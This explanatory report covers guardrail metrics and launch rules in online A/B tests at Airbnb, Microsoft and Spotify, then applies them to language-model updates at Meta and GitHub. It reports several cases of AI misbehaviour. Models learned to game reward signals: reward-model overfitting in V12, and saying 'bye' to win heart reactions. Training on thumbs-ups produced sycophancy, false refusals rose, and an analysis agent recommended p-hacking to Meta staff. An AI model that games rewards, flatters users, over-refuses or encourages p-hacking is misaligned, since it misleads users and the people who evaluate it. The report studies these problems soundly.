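Lopez Kaufman and colleagues describe almost the same case at Booking.com, where extra images could drive away visitors with slow connections. When the company's software detects that visitors are missing selectively, it hides the comparison between the groups from the experiment's owner. If visitors are missing for reasons unrelated to the change, it shows a warning and lets the owner decide. Hiding the comparison was stricter than how the company handled commercial harm at the time.

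A mismatch can have a technical cause unrelated to users' behaviour. In 2020, a bug in a Microsoft product gave some users duplicate device IDs. After Microsoft fixed the bug, one experiment's treatment group still read the old IDs while the control group read the new ones, so the treatment group appeared too large. An alert led the team to find the fault and restart the test.

But equal groups don't guarantee a valid test. In one Microsoft News experiment, a configuration error removed the search box from the page in both groups. User satisfaction fell sharply, but equally in treatment and control, so comparing them showed no difference. Microsoft found the problem by comparing both groups with ordinary users outside the experiment, and now recommends this as a standard check.

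### Escalation and the launch decision

A guardrail breach in a valid, finished experiment usually leads to a review. Airbnb has published some of the most specific rules for this. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a report on the work of Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three guardrails, including an impact guardrail and a power guardrail. The impact guardrail sends an experiment to review if a metric falls by more than a threshold *t*. The power guardrail requires enough data to make that check meaningful, for example a standard error below 0.8 × *t*.

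Suppose the threshold for bookings is a 0.5% fall. The standard error must then be below 0.4%. If the photograph team has a standard error of 0.6% after a week, it needs (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25 times as many users. When the standard error is just under 0.4%, the impact guardrail performs like this:

| True effect on bookings | Chance of a review |
|---|---|
| No change | 11% |
| 0.5% fall | 50% |
| 1% fall | 89% |

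So with the minimum amount of data, the guardrail catches most losses of twice the threshold but only half of the losses exactly at it. A multiple smaller than 0.8 would make the guardrail more reliable but the experiment longer.

Airbnb uses the third guardrail, "stat sig negative", for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue. It sends any statistically significant fall to review, however small. A 0.3% fall in revenue with a standard error of 0.1% would pass an impact guardrail set at 0.5%, but this guardrail sends it to review because it is three standard errors from zero.

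Experiments that cover only a small share of users would take too long to satisfy the power guardrail, so Airbnb can give them a higher threshold. If an experiment covers a quarter of users, its standard error is about twice that of an experiment on all users, and doubling the threshold from 0.5% to 1% keeps the running time the same. The higher threshold still limits the overall harm, because a 1% fall among a quarter of users is a fall of only 0.25% across all users.

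A breach goes to a group of stakeholders, who decide whether the experiment should continue. They would review a case like the house-rules test, where one team's gain in bookings came with lower review ratings. Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them. PostHog says Airbnb runs thousands of experiments a month. Even at 2,000 a month, the flagged experiments would be just over 1% of the total, far below the 11% in the table for changes that do nothing. Therefore, either most experiments are much more precise than the rule requires, or the guardrails apply to only some of them.

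Microsoft has no standard rule for a change that improves the OEC but breaches a guardrail. It says Bing has weighted its key metrics to reflect the direction of the business and how those metrics moved in past experiments. The whole organisation agrees on the weights before a test, so teams can make most launch decisions on their own.

A team may also accept a breach that it planned for. Microsoft (2024) describes how its experimentation group rebuilt its infrastructure to improve security. The group expected each request to take 30 to 40 milliseconds longer, or about 5–10%, and accepted this for the added security. But in the experiment, the time until users saw something useful doubled on some parts of the site, partly because pages sent certain requests one after another. The group changed the network route, tested again and launched. A metric for single requests would have missed most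 of this slowdown, so Microsoft recommends guardrails for the whole product even when a change is invisible to users.

Without a shared record of such decisions, another team may reverse them. In an example from Microsoft, a product team launches a change that pleases users but slows the page. A few weeks later, the performance team notices the slowdown and removes the change. Both teams report an improvement, although the product is back where it started.

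### What Spotify's 42% figure counts

Airbnb stops five experiments a month, whereas Rydberg writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. But later in the same article, he says that 42% of changes "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered". A change with no effect would count under the second definition but not the first. In *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (2026), Rydberg describes the 42% as experiments that teams decided not to ship after guardrails detected problems.

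Spotify's earlier *Beyond Winning*, from 2025, suggests what the 42% could include. It reports that about 64% of experiments produce a clear basis for a decision and about 12% are wins, meaning that a success metric improves and nothing gets worse. The rest of that 64%, about 52% of all experiments, are either regressions or tests that reliably found no effect. If the 42% counted only regressions and came from the same experiments, only about 10% would be reliable findings of no effect. That's possible, but Spotify doesn't publish the split.

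Even the narrower definition doesn't show how often a guardrail stops a change that improved a success metric. In the 2025 account, a regression is a significant fall in any metric, including the one the team hoped to improve, so many of the stopped changes may not have improved any success metric. Spotify also counts each restart as a new experiment, so one buggy feature can add several failures to the total.

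Spotify has a formal statistical rule that produces recommendations, but people make the decision, so the 42% figure isn't a count of launches that guardrails blocked automatically. Rydberg says that when the main metric improves and a guardrail gets worse, the team should investigate how large and lasting the harm is and then make a judgement. Airbnb's figure counts only experiments that went to a special review, so we can't compare it with Spotify's to tell which company has stricter guardrails.

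### Do guardrails slow teams down and block good changes?

Lin and colleagues write that Airbnb's engineers expected resistance to Safe Deploys because teams might worry about losing control over their own experiments and having to restart them after false alarms. A year after Airbnb switched the system on by default, teams were using it for over 85% of experiment starts, and the company credited it with preventing dozens of incidents. People often leave defaults alone, so the 85% isn't strong evidence that teams like the system, but it suggests that false alarms were tolerable. About a quarter of teams had previously increased exposure by hand and checked the metrics at each step, so for them the system automated existing work.

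The best evidence on speed comes from LinkedIn, where Xu and colleagues applied their rollout software's rules to data from 484 past experiments. The typical experiment that passed would have reached 50% of traffic in 12 days, about half the time it actually took. At the 5% stage, the software would have recommended moving 58% of the experiments forward after one day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those recommendations to a stop.

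The same replay gives some support to the worry about stopping good changes. The software stopped 29% of the experiments before they reached 50%, and Xu and colleagues think teams had probably designed these to move metrics. Since the formula treats large improvements as risks, some of the 29% may have been successes. The replay shows that the recommendations were fast and consistent, but it can't show that the recommendations were correct, because nobody knew which changes were harmful.

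At Airbnb, about 20 of the 25 experiments flagged each month went ahead after review, which suggests that guardrails delay good changes more often than they block them. But the high approval rate could mean either that most flags were false alarms or that reviewers were too lenient. Data on how the approved changes performed after launch would help settle which.

Defenders of guardrails also point to the harm they prevent. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi et al., 2013) reports that Bing's system identified many harmful features that important people at the company had been excited about. Not launching them saved Bing an amount comparable to what its good ideas gained, at a time when 1% of its US revenue was $10 million a year. The second test in Microsoft's infrastructure project took more than ten rounds, which is slow, but several of the problems it found had passed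 every automated software test or would have been easy to miss in ordinary monitoring.

Rydberg argues that guardrails matter more now that AI tools have made features easier to build. If half of a team's features improve the product and the team goes from 10 features a quarter to 40, he calculates that the number that make the product worse rises from 5 to 20. This assumes that every feature that doesn't help does harm. He writes elsewhere that about a third of Microsoft's experiments are positive, a third flat and a third negative. At that rate, the number of harmful features would rise from about 3 to 13. The argument still holds at the lower rate, but Spotify has a commercial interest in it because it sells its experimentation platform to other companies.

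The Bing figures are from 2013, LinkedIn's replay is from 2018 and Booking.com's count of wrongful stops is from 2019, so current practice at these companies may differ. Newer accounts exist for Microsoft and Spotify, and *Meta-experiments* (Mueller, 2024) describes more recent work at Booking.com, which ran A/B tests on its own experimentation process. One of those tests helped teams run more experiments with enough statistical power. A company could study guardrails the same way, by sending a random half of the flagged experiments to review, letting the teams decide on the other half, and comparing how long the launches took and how the metrics looked months later.

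## What error rates does a rule with many guardrails produce?

A launch rule can let through a change the company should have stopped, or block one it should have launched. Adding guardrails never makes a given bad change more likely to get through, but it makes the rule block many more good changes unless the company also collects more data. Spotify's statisticians have calculated both error rates for the rule behind its launch recommendations.

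### Spotify's decision rule

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* sets out the rule. Spotify's software recommends a launch only if:

1. at least one success metric has improved significantly;
2. every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test;
3. no success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric has significantly deteriorated;
4. no validity check, such as the one for sample ratio mismatch, has failed.

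The tests in the first three conditions have different hypotheses. In the table, δ is the change's true effect on a metric where higher is better, and ε is the guardrail's margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the result is significant | Effect assumed when planning the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | δ ≤ 0 | The metric improved | The smallest gain the team wants to detect |
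| Guardrail | δ ≤ −ε | Any fall is smaller than the margin | No effect (δ = 0) |
| Deterioration | δ ≥ 0 | The metric got worse | None |

The guardrail test assumes that the change did unacceptable harm unless the data show otherwise, whereas the deterioration test assumes that it did no harm. A false positive on a guardrail is therefore a false pass, in which a change passes even though it lowered the metric by the margin or more.

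### Why only success metrics count in the correction

Suppose an experiment has two independent success metrics and the change affects neither. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one metric appears to improve is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%. Spotify deals with this through the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of success metrics, *S*. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

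$$P(\text{at least one false success}) \le S \times \frac{\alpha}{S} = \alpha$$

This holds however closely the metrics are related.

Guardrails work differently because a change has to pass all of them. If a change has lowered guardrail *j* by its full margin or more, it can't launch without passing the test on *j*, so:

$$P(\text{all guardrails pass}) \le P(\text{guardrail } j \text{ passes}) \le \alpha$$

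Each extra guardrail is one more test to pass, so it can only reduce the probability of passing them all. Spotify's *Lesson 3*, from a course for experimenters, compares this to rolling dice. With five dice, the chance of at least one six is about 60%, but the chance of five sixes is 1 in 7,776.

In an experiment with 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails, Spotify would therefore test each success metric at 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 and each guardrail at 0.05. A company that divided by all 12 metrics would test each at 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004 and need about 54% more users to keep the same power on its success metrics. The deterioration tests and validity checks don't add to the divisor either, because they can only block a launch.

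They do count when Spotify decides whether to stop an experiment early. One significant deterioration is enough to stop it, so every test adds another chance of a false alarm. Fourteen independent tests (12 metrics and 2 validity checks) at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 51% of harmless experiments. The company therefore corrects for all 14 when deciding whether to stop.

Some AI researchers already use the all-must-pass rule to compare models offline. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, accepts a method that uses fewer resources as non-inferior only if it stays within the margin on each of two benchmarks, and does not correct for testing twice.

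### The cost in power

Harmless changes must also pass every guardrail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a change that affects none of them passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. The rule would block about nine in ten harmless changes, including those that really improve the success metric.

To keep the power of the whole decision at 1 − β, Spotify's statisticians divide the acceptable failure rate β between the *G* guardrails and the success condition. Each test then needs a power of:

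$$1 - \frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

With ten guardrails and a target of 80%, this is 1 − 0.2 / 11 ≈ 98.2%. The number of users a guardrail needs is proportional to the square of the sum of two values from the normal distribution, one for the significance level (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test) and one for the power (0.842 for 80%, 2.093 for 98.2%). The increase is therefore:

$$\frac{(1.645 + 2.093)^2}{(1.645 + 0.842)^2} \approx 2.3$$

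For a return rate of 40% and a margin of half a percentage point, that means increasing each group from about 119,000 users to about 268,000.

| Guardrails | Chance that a harmless change passes all of them at 80% power each | Corrected power per test | Users needed, relative to 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 41% | 96% | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 2.3 times |
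| 20 | 1% | 99.0% | 2.6 times |

The first few guardrails account for most of the increase in the required sample. Going from ten to twenty adds only about 14%, so halving a long list doesn't shrink the sample much. Dropping a single very noisy metric may shrink it much more, because the experiment has to be large enough for the guardrail that needs the most users.

The correction assumes the worst case, in which the guardrails are independent. If they are strongly correlated, a change that passes one will usually pass the others, and the experiment is larger than it needs to be. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a paper from Spotify, reports simulations of experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails, in which the change was good and the target power was 80%. With independent metrics and no corrections, the rule approved the change only 26% of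 the time. With the full correction, it approved the change 86% of the time when the metrics were independent and 95% when they were almost perfectly correlated.

They also simulated changes that had no effect. With no corrections and independent metrics, 23% of these changes appeared to improve a success metric, but the rule approved only 4.7% because guardrail tests with low power blocked most of the rest. When the guardrails were almost perfectly correlated, they blocked fewer changes and the rule approved 11%. So a company that makes its guardrail tests more powerful without correcting its success-metric tests may launch more useless changes.

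Deterioration tests and validity checks reduce power a little further. If α₋ is the total false-alarm rate that the company allows for them, the acceptable failure rate for each success and guardrail test becomes:

$$\frac{\beta - \alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}$$

With ten guardrails, adding checks with a 5% false-alarm rate raises the power each test needs from 98.2% to 98.6%. If that rate were 20%, the checks alone could block a fifth of good changes, so no number of users would guarantee 80% power overall.

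Few companies that buy their testing software get help with this. In May 2026, Spotify compared its own platform with eight competitors and found that two, GrowthBook and Optimizely, left guardrails out of the correction for success metrics. None of the eight fully accounted for the roles of metrics in its sample-size calculator. Spotify is itself a vendor and relied on its competitors' public documentation, so its comparison is weaker evidence than an independent one.

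A company that can't get enough users could apply fewer guardrails to each experiment. In the recommender system that *AgentX* describes, each experiment is checked mainly against the guardrails for its own domain and a few system-wide stability metrics, but a language-model update is harder to confine to one domain.

Spotify also lets teams use guardrails without a margin, which block a launch only if the metric has significantly deteriorated. According to Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, new teams often start with these, and almost all teams use non-inferiority tests within a year. Guardrails without a margin don't increase the sample size, but they protect much less well than non-inferiority tests. With 119,000 users per group, a non-inferiority test passes a true half-point fall in the return rate 5% of the time. A deterioration test at the same level misses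 it 20% of the time, and 58% of the time if the company divides the 5% among 14 tests.

Another option is a wider margin. Making the margin one and a half times as wide offsets the entire increase in sample size that ten guardrails require, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. But the 5% limit on false passes then applies only to larger harms. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* warns that inexperienced teams tend to set margins so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real harm. A company should decide how much harm it can accept before it calculates the sample size. The margin also applies to each launch separately, so ten launches that each lose 0.4 points would all be within a half-point margin but would lose four points together.

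### What changed in 1,296 Spotify experiments

In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) applied different corrections to 1,296 past experiments at Spotify, which contained 1,840 comparisons between a treatment and a control. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. With no correction, 32.3% of the comparisons met the conditions for launch. With a Bonferroni correction on the success metrics only, 23.1% did.

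These aren't Spotify's actual launch rates, because the analysis included rollouts, which only need to pass their guardrails, and left out the deterioration tests and validity checks. The analysis also can't show how many of the extra 9.2 percentage points were false positives, because nobody knows which changes really worked.

Schultzberg cites an estimate by Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), based on nearly 5,000 effects from Optimizely experiments, that about 70% of tested effects are zero. They also estimated that 18–25% of significant results were false, even in correctly run tests of a single metric at the 5% level. This share can be much higher than 5% because so many of the tested changes have no effect.

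Leaving guardrails out of the correction mattered less than the example with 12 metrics suggests. When Schultzberg wrongly included them, the Bonferroni rate fell only from 23.1% to 22.7%, a difference of about seven comparisons. The effect was larger for Holm's method, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni, whose rate was about 23.2% with the guardrails included and 27.7% without them.

That last figure is puzzling because Spotify's rule requires only one significant improvement, so Holm's method and Bonferroni should nearly always agree. Both compare the smallest p-value with α/*S*, and Holm's method relaxes the threshold for the other metrics only if the smallest one passes. The two can disagree only if one success metric got significantly worse and another improved by enough to pass the relaxed threshold but not the strict one, and Spotify's full rule would normally block such a change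 because of the deterioration. Schultzberg attributes Holm's advantage to p-values that differ between metrics, but this can't be the whole explanation, so the 4.5-point gap is poor evidence that Spotify would launch more good changes by switching to Holm's method.

Schultzberg prefers Bonferroni, mainly because it gives a usable confidence interval for every metric and makes the sample size easy to calculate in advance.

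### Is a false pass an error if the benefit is real?

Schultzberg also gives an informal argument for leaving guardrails out of the correction. He writes that if a change falsely passes a guardrail but its effect on a success metric is real, "shipping is actually correct". If that effect is a false positive, the mistake comes from the success metric and the guardrail is irrelevant. In *Are Optimal Multiple Testing Corrections Optimal for You?* (2026), a blog post on the same analysis, he says a false positive on a guardrail "cannot cause you to ship something that doesn't work".

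This is true if "work" means improving a success metric. But a chatbot update could really improve users' ratings of its answers while lowering the accuracy of its medical advice by more than the margin, and the accuracy metric could still pass its test by chance. On Schultzberg's account, launching that update is not an error, even though the guardrail was meant to prevent it. For a safety gate, this launch has to count as an error. Arguably it should for Spotify too, because a company that makes a metric a guardrail has already decided that gains elsewhere don't make up for a large loss in it.

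His conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because the inequality for guardrails doesn't include the success metric. A change that lowers accuracy by the margin or more must still pass the accuracy test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, however large its benefit. The formal proof in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* covers this case, because its null hypothesis is true if no success metric improved or if any guardrail fell by its margin or more. The significance level for guardrails can therefore stay at 5% even when the company counts every false pass as an error.

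The chance of a false pass is highest, at 5%, when one metric has fallen by exactly its margin and the others are well within theirs. In an experiment with 80% power on that guardrail, the chance drops to about 0.2% if the fall is one and a half times the margin. Adding users lowers the chance further for falls larger than the margin, but not for a fall of exactly the margin. The extra users that ten guardrails require mostly make the gate less likely to block a good change.

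### Choosing among several candidates

The 5% limit applies to each degraded candidate separately. Suppose an AI company tests five versions of a model update, each of which has lowered a guardrail by exactly its margin. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is:

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

The all-must-pass rule gives no protection here, because the company needs only one version to pass. The same problem arises if the company slightly adjusts a rejected update and resubmits it without repairing the damage. After 14 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is above 50%. This chance is somewhat lower if the versions share a control group, because their errors are then correlated.

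The company can restore the 5% limit by dividing the significance level by the number of candidates. With five candidates, it would test each guardrail at 1%, however many guardrails there are. In the return-rate example with ten guardrails, this raises the number of users needed per group from about 268,000 to 375,000. The company has to set the number of attempts in advance, or the correction will be too small.

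It could also pick one candidate using early data and then test only that candidate on new data. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, warn that using the same data to pick a candidate whose ordinary confidence bound looks safe and to test it can push the error rate far above the stated level. They use a small part of the data to select candidates and the rest to test them. When they test several at once, they use simultaneous bounds, which are wide enough that all of them hold together with the chosen probability. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) simulates an algorithm that screens many treatments before a final A/B test checks the winner, and finds that the false-positive rate depends mainly on the final test, not on how the algorithm chose the winner.

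*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which treating one group affects another. A ride-hailing company can pay drivers a bonus to work in some zones of a city, but this may draw drivers away from neighbouring zones where passengers already wait longest. The company has 8 to 16 candidate plans and wants the one that adds the most trips. The guardrail is the number of trips in the 46 zones with the longest waits.

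Their method calculates a cautious estimate for each plan:

$$\text{lower bound} = \text{estimated effect} - \text{bias bound} - c \times \text{standard error}$$

The multiplier *c* is large enough to cover all the plans at once. The company needs the bias bound because past experiments rarely contain the exact pattern of neighbouring bonuses that a plan would create, so it has to extrapolate from similar patterns. If no plan has both a lower bound within the margin and a positive estimated gain, the company changes nothing.

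Kim and colleagues tested the method on data from 3.1 million New York trips, with simulated bonus effects. In the scenario where the plan with the most trips could also be the most harmful, a rule that used only the plain estimates breached the guardrail in 16% of its selections. Simultaneous bounds, which allow for chance across all the plans, provided most of the protection, cutting the rate to 0.7%. Adding a bias bound cut it to 0.06%.

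This protection reduced the average gain. The full method made no change in about a quarter of the simulations, and it gained an average of 176 trips per half hour, compared with 307 for the rule that treated the estimates as exact. Some of the extra trips under that rule came from plans that breached the guardrail, but a company using the full method would also give up safe improvements.

The method also depends on knowing who affects whom. Kim and colleagues tested it with effects that followed the flow of trips between zones, while the method still assumed that only neighbouring zones mattered. In that test, 56% of its selections breached the guardrail. With some other kinds of spillover that the method left out, breaches became more common with more data, because the bounds narrowed around a biased estimate.

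## Which A/B testing practices already work for language-model updates?

Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of the language model behind its AI characters and ran an A/B test on each one. Users create these characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for entertainment and company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta built, tested and released each version. All the versions started from Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, but the testing procedure would work the same way with a newer one.

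Each version after the first public launch went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta collects recent conversations, removes unsafe or private material and draws a varied sample. No single character may supply more than 3% of it.
2. Annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. Meta trains reward models, which score replies by predicting the annotators' choices. Other models predict what users will do, such as continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up.
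4. Meta trains a new chat model to produce replies that score highly.
5. Staff compare the candidate models in offline evaluations and pick the best one.
6. Meta runs a seven-day A/B test against the current model, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

Engagement measures what users do over a week, so training can't optimise it directly. Training instead optimises the score that the reward models give each reply, and the A/B test shows whether higher scores led to more engagement.

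### Engagement as the success criterion

Meta's success criterion has two parts. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people chat. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user *i* engages with the characters on day *d* and 0 otherwise. With *n* users in a group and *D* days in the test:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right)$$

Someone who chats on two days out of seven contributes 2/7. Engagement depth measures how much people chat if they chat at all. Let $S_i$ be the number of messages user *i* sends during the test, and let $A_i$ be 1 if that number is above zero and 0 otherwise:

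$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

For both metrics, Meta reports the percentage lift, 100 × (treatment / control − 1).

Depth is averaged only over people who send messages, so it can rise when a model drives people away. Suppose 400 people in the control group chat, half of them sending 30 messages and half sending 10, for an average of 20. If the new model drives away 100 of the lighter users and changes nothing else, the average rises 17%, to (200 × 30 + 100 × 10) / 300 ≈ 23.3, although nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall, so a team has to read the two metrics together.

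| Version | Breadth lift (95% interval) | Depth lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to +1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to +8.0) |
| V9 | +1.7% (+0.7 to +2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to +6.0) |
| V10 | +2.1% (+0.9 to +3.3) | +3.8% (+0.4 to +7.3) |
| V11 | +4.5% (+3.5 to +5.5) | +18.2% (+15.8 to +20.7) |
| V12 | +0.1% (−0.4 to +0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | +2.1% (+1.6 to +2.7) | +19.4% (+17.2 to +21.7) |
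| V14 | +8.8% (+6.5 to +11.2) | +11.2% (+7.4 to +15.2) |
| V15 | +0.4% (−0.1 to +0.9) | +5.0% (+4.0 to +6.0) |

Seven of the eight versions had a positive effect on depth. Nie and colleagues count all seven as positive on breadth too, but V8's breadth was slightly negative, and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both metrics significantly. They single out V11 and V14 as notable successes. V12 failed, with no gain in breadth and a significant loss of depth, so Spotify's rule against any significant deterioration would have stopped it. Nie and colleagues list V12 among the deployed versions and don't describe any engagement threshold that releases had to meet after the public launch.

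Some of the gains had little to do with how the characters talk. V9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole release did.

Engagement is a more natural goal for an entertainment product than for a chatbot that gives tax advice. Still, Nie and colleagues don't report checking breadth or depth against labelled experiments, whereas Bing did check its metrics this way. V14's users clearly came back more often, but these tests can't show whether they were better off.

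### V12 and the ceiling on reward-model scores

Before each release, Meta gives the new and old models the same prompts and calculates the reward-model win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new model's reply higher. A win rate of 50% means no difference. V12 looked much better than V11 on user traffic, where its win rate was 70.7%, but worse on internal traffic from Meta's staff and contractors, where its win rate was 43.7%.

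Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Training pushes the model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. At first these are mostly better replies, but after enough training they include replies that the reward model overrates. Reward models could easily make such errors. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024, just before V12's release, correctly predicted annotators' choices in the next batch of live chats only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

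Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Unlike most guardrails, which limit how far a metric may fall, this one sets an upper limit. LinkedIn's rollout formula also counts large gains as risks, but Meta has more reason to suspect them because its training process is designed to raise the score.

The evidence for a 65% limit in particular is thin. V11 did very well with a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic. V14, which came after the new rule, had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 all kept to the limit, which doesn't fit V14's 68.1%, though elsewhere they give the limit as 70%.

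The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 much more clearly, at 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Nie and colleagues treat a large gap as a warning sign, and it looks like the better guardrail on these data. But Meta had only one failure, so nobody can say how often either rule would miss a bad model or stop a good one.

### Which checks could stop a release

Meta treated safety as a hard gate and deployed only models that had passed both automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Separate classifiers block unsafe prompts and replies during live conversations. For the first public launch in July 2024, Meta also had thresholds for engagement and for steerability, meaning how well the model follows the instructions for its character.

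Meta also computed a set of response metrics on fixed prompts. It used simple rules to measure reply length, lists, emojis, repetitive templates and walls of text. It used a model judge (a language model that scores replies) to measure positive sentiment, violations of a character's instructions, cooperativeness, preachy tone and most false refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

Nie and colleagues describe these as metrics that Meta monitored and used to correct later versions, but don't say that any of them could block a release. On internal prompts, for example, false refusals rose from 17% in V4 to 29% in V5, then fell to 22% by V7. Meta also tracked standard benchmarks, and went ahead with V14 even though the score on one coding test had fallen from 70% in V8 to 56%. That's reasonable for an entertainment product, but a company with a general assistant would probably want a margin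 limiting how far coding scores can fall.

None of the published response metrics measures sycophancy. Positive sentiment rose from 47% of replies in V1 to 63% in V8, and Nie and colleagues count the rise as an improvement. A sycophantic model would do well on most of these metrics, because flattering replies, like the one that praises the cold-soup café, are upbeat, cooperative and rarely preachy.

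Nie and colleagues at Meta found that users often leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that a model trained on this signal shows the same sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They therefore kept predicted thumbs-ups out of the direct reward in reinforcement learning, though they still used them to help choose training examples. This removes one cause of sycophancy but doesn't show whether V14 flatters people more than V13 did.

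### Random assignment

Random assignment works for a model update much as it does for a web page. In *Experimentation in Generative AI*, Akinci and Chiu describe how Microsoft's C++ team used an A/B test to swap the model behind a code-explanation feature for a smaller, faster one. They point out that speed matters most for features that developers use while typing, whereas a tool that reviews finished code benefits more from careful reasoning. So the same new model might pass in one product and fail in another.

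A team has to test the parts of an update separately to find out which one caused an effect. Meta did this for some training choices. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on older prompts. The newer prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. Such tests use a lot of compute and user traffic because each one needs its own trained model and its own share of users.

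Teams also need to analyse the data by user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a model trained for Meta's general assistant. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply. The weight was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. In an A/B test, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one.

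Meta assigned users at random, but Han and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals as if the million prompts in each group were independent. Prompts from the same user are not independent, because a few people leave hearts constantly and most never do, so the true variance is larger than the calculated one. If it is just 17% larger, the 9.7% result is no longer significant. The 28% result would stay significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up each user's behaviour first and calculating the variance across users.

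Companies could save time by using language models to simulate users in A/B tests. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, a paper from Spotify, Persson (2026) tested this approach on past A/B tests from the news site Upworthy. The simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Statistical calibration closed the gap, but it requires data from real people, and Persson argues that the necessary assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most time.

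### Fixed decision rules

A model judge can score a reply's length, tone, confidence and many other features in minutes, so a team that badly wants to launch can nearly always find one that improved. A written launch rule is therefore even more important for a model update than for a new button. The rule should include the judge's instructions and the prompts as well as the metrics, margins and duration.

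AI tools have made it easier to break such rules. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built to help Meta's staff analyse experiments. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, or searching the data for a significant result, for example by removing unfavourable days. One user asked it whether any seven-day period was significant. A two-week test contains eight such periods, so a change with no benefit has several chances to appear beneficial. Meta now audits sessions for such requests, and Daley and colleagues conclude that launch decisions should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

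According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company ships a new code-completion model for Copilot, its coding assistant, only when statistically significant improvements hold up in real use. Over the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly 30 candidates for a related feature that predicts a developer's next edit, and none was good enough to replace the model from May. With so many candidates, one could win by chance. GitHub lowers this risk by first running offline tests and trials with its own engineers, then sending only the most promising candidates to an A/B test.

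A strict launch rule doesn't help much if it uses the wrong metric. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters developers keep. During training, an early version of a new model learned to add too many code comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

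Han and colleagues suggest using a model's average predicted Love score on 10,000 fixed prompts to decide whether to block its release before any user sees it. Across ten earlier versions, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of real Love reactions in A/B tests. They suggest using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety.

Their experiment shows why the other checks matter. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the models learned to say goodbye more often. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which sometimes said it every turn. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. A guardrail with a 5% margin on helpfulness would have stopped the aggressive version and, if the test was precise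 enough, passed the moderate one.

The 0.95 correlation also comes from models that Meta had not trained directly on the Love score, so it may not hold for models trained that way. With V12, a score stopped predicting users' behaviour once training had pushed it too far.

### Staged rollout

The early stages of an ordinary feature's rollout catch crashes and slow pages. A language-model rollout also needs a person or a model judge to read a sample of the replies at each stage. Akinci and Chiu recommend starting with as little as a few thousand samples to find out whether the precautions against inappropriate output work with real users.

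Companies can also test a new model on live traffic before anyone sees its replies. Microsoft's 2023 guide *How to Evaluate LLMs* calls this a shadow experiment. The new and current models answer the same prompt, but the user sees only the current model's answer. Because the prompts are identical, differences between users cancel out and the test needs less data. Microsoft uses it to measure cost, speed and the share of replies that safety filters catch. A team could also use a language model as a judge to compare how flattering the two replies are.

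Shadow experiments can't measure how users react to the new replies. They are also poorly suited to long conversations, because each user message responds to the old model's answer. If the new model flatters people a little more with every turn, a shadow experiment will probably miss it.

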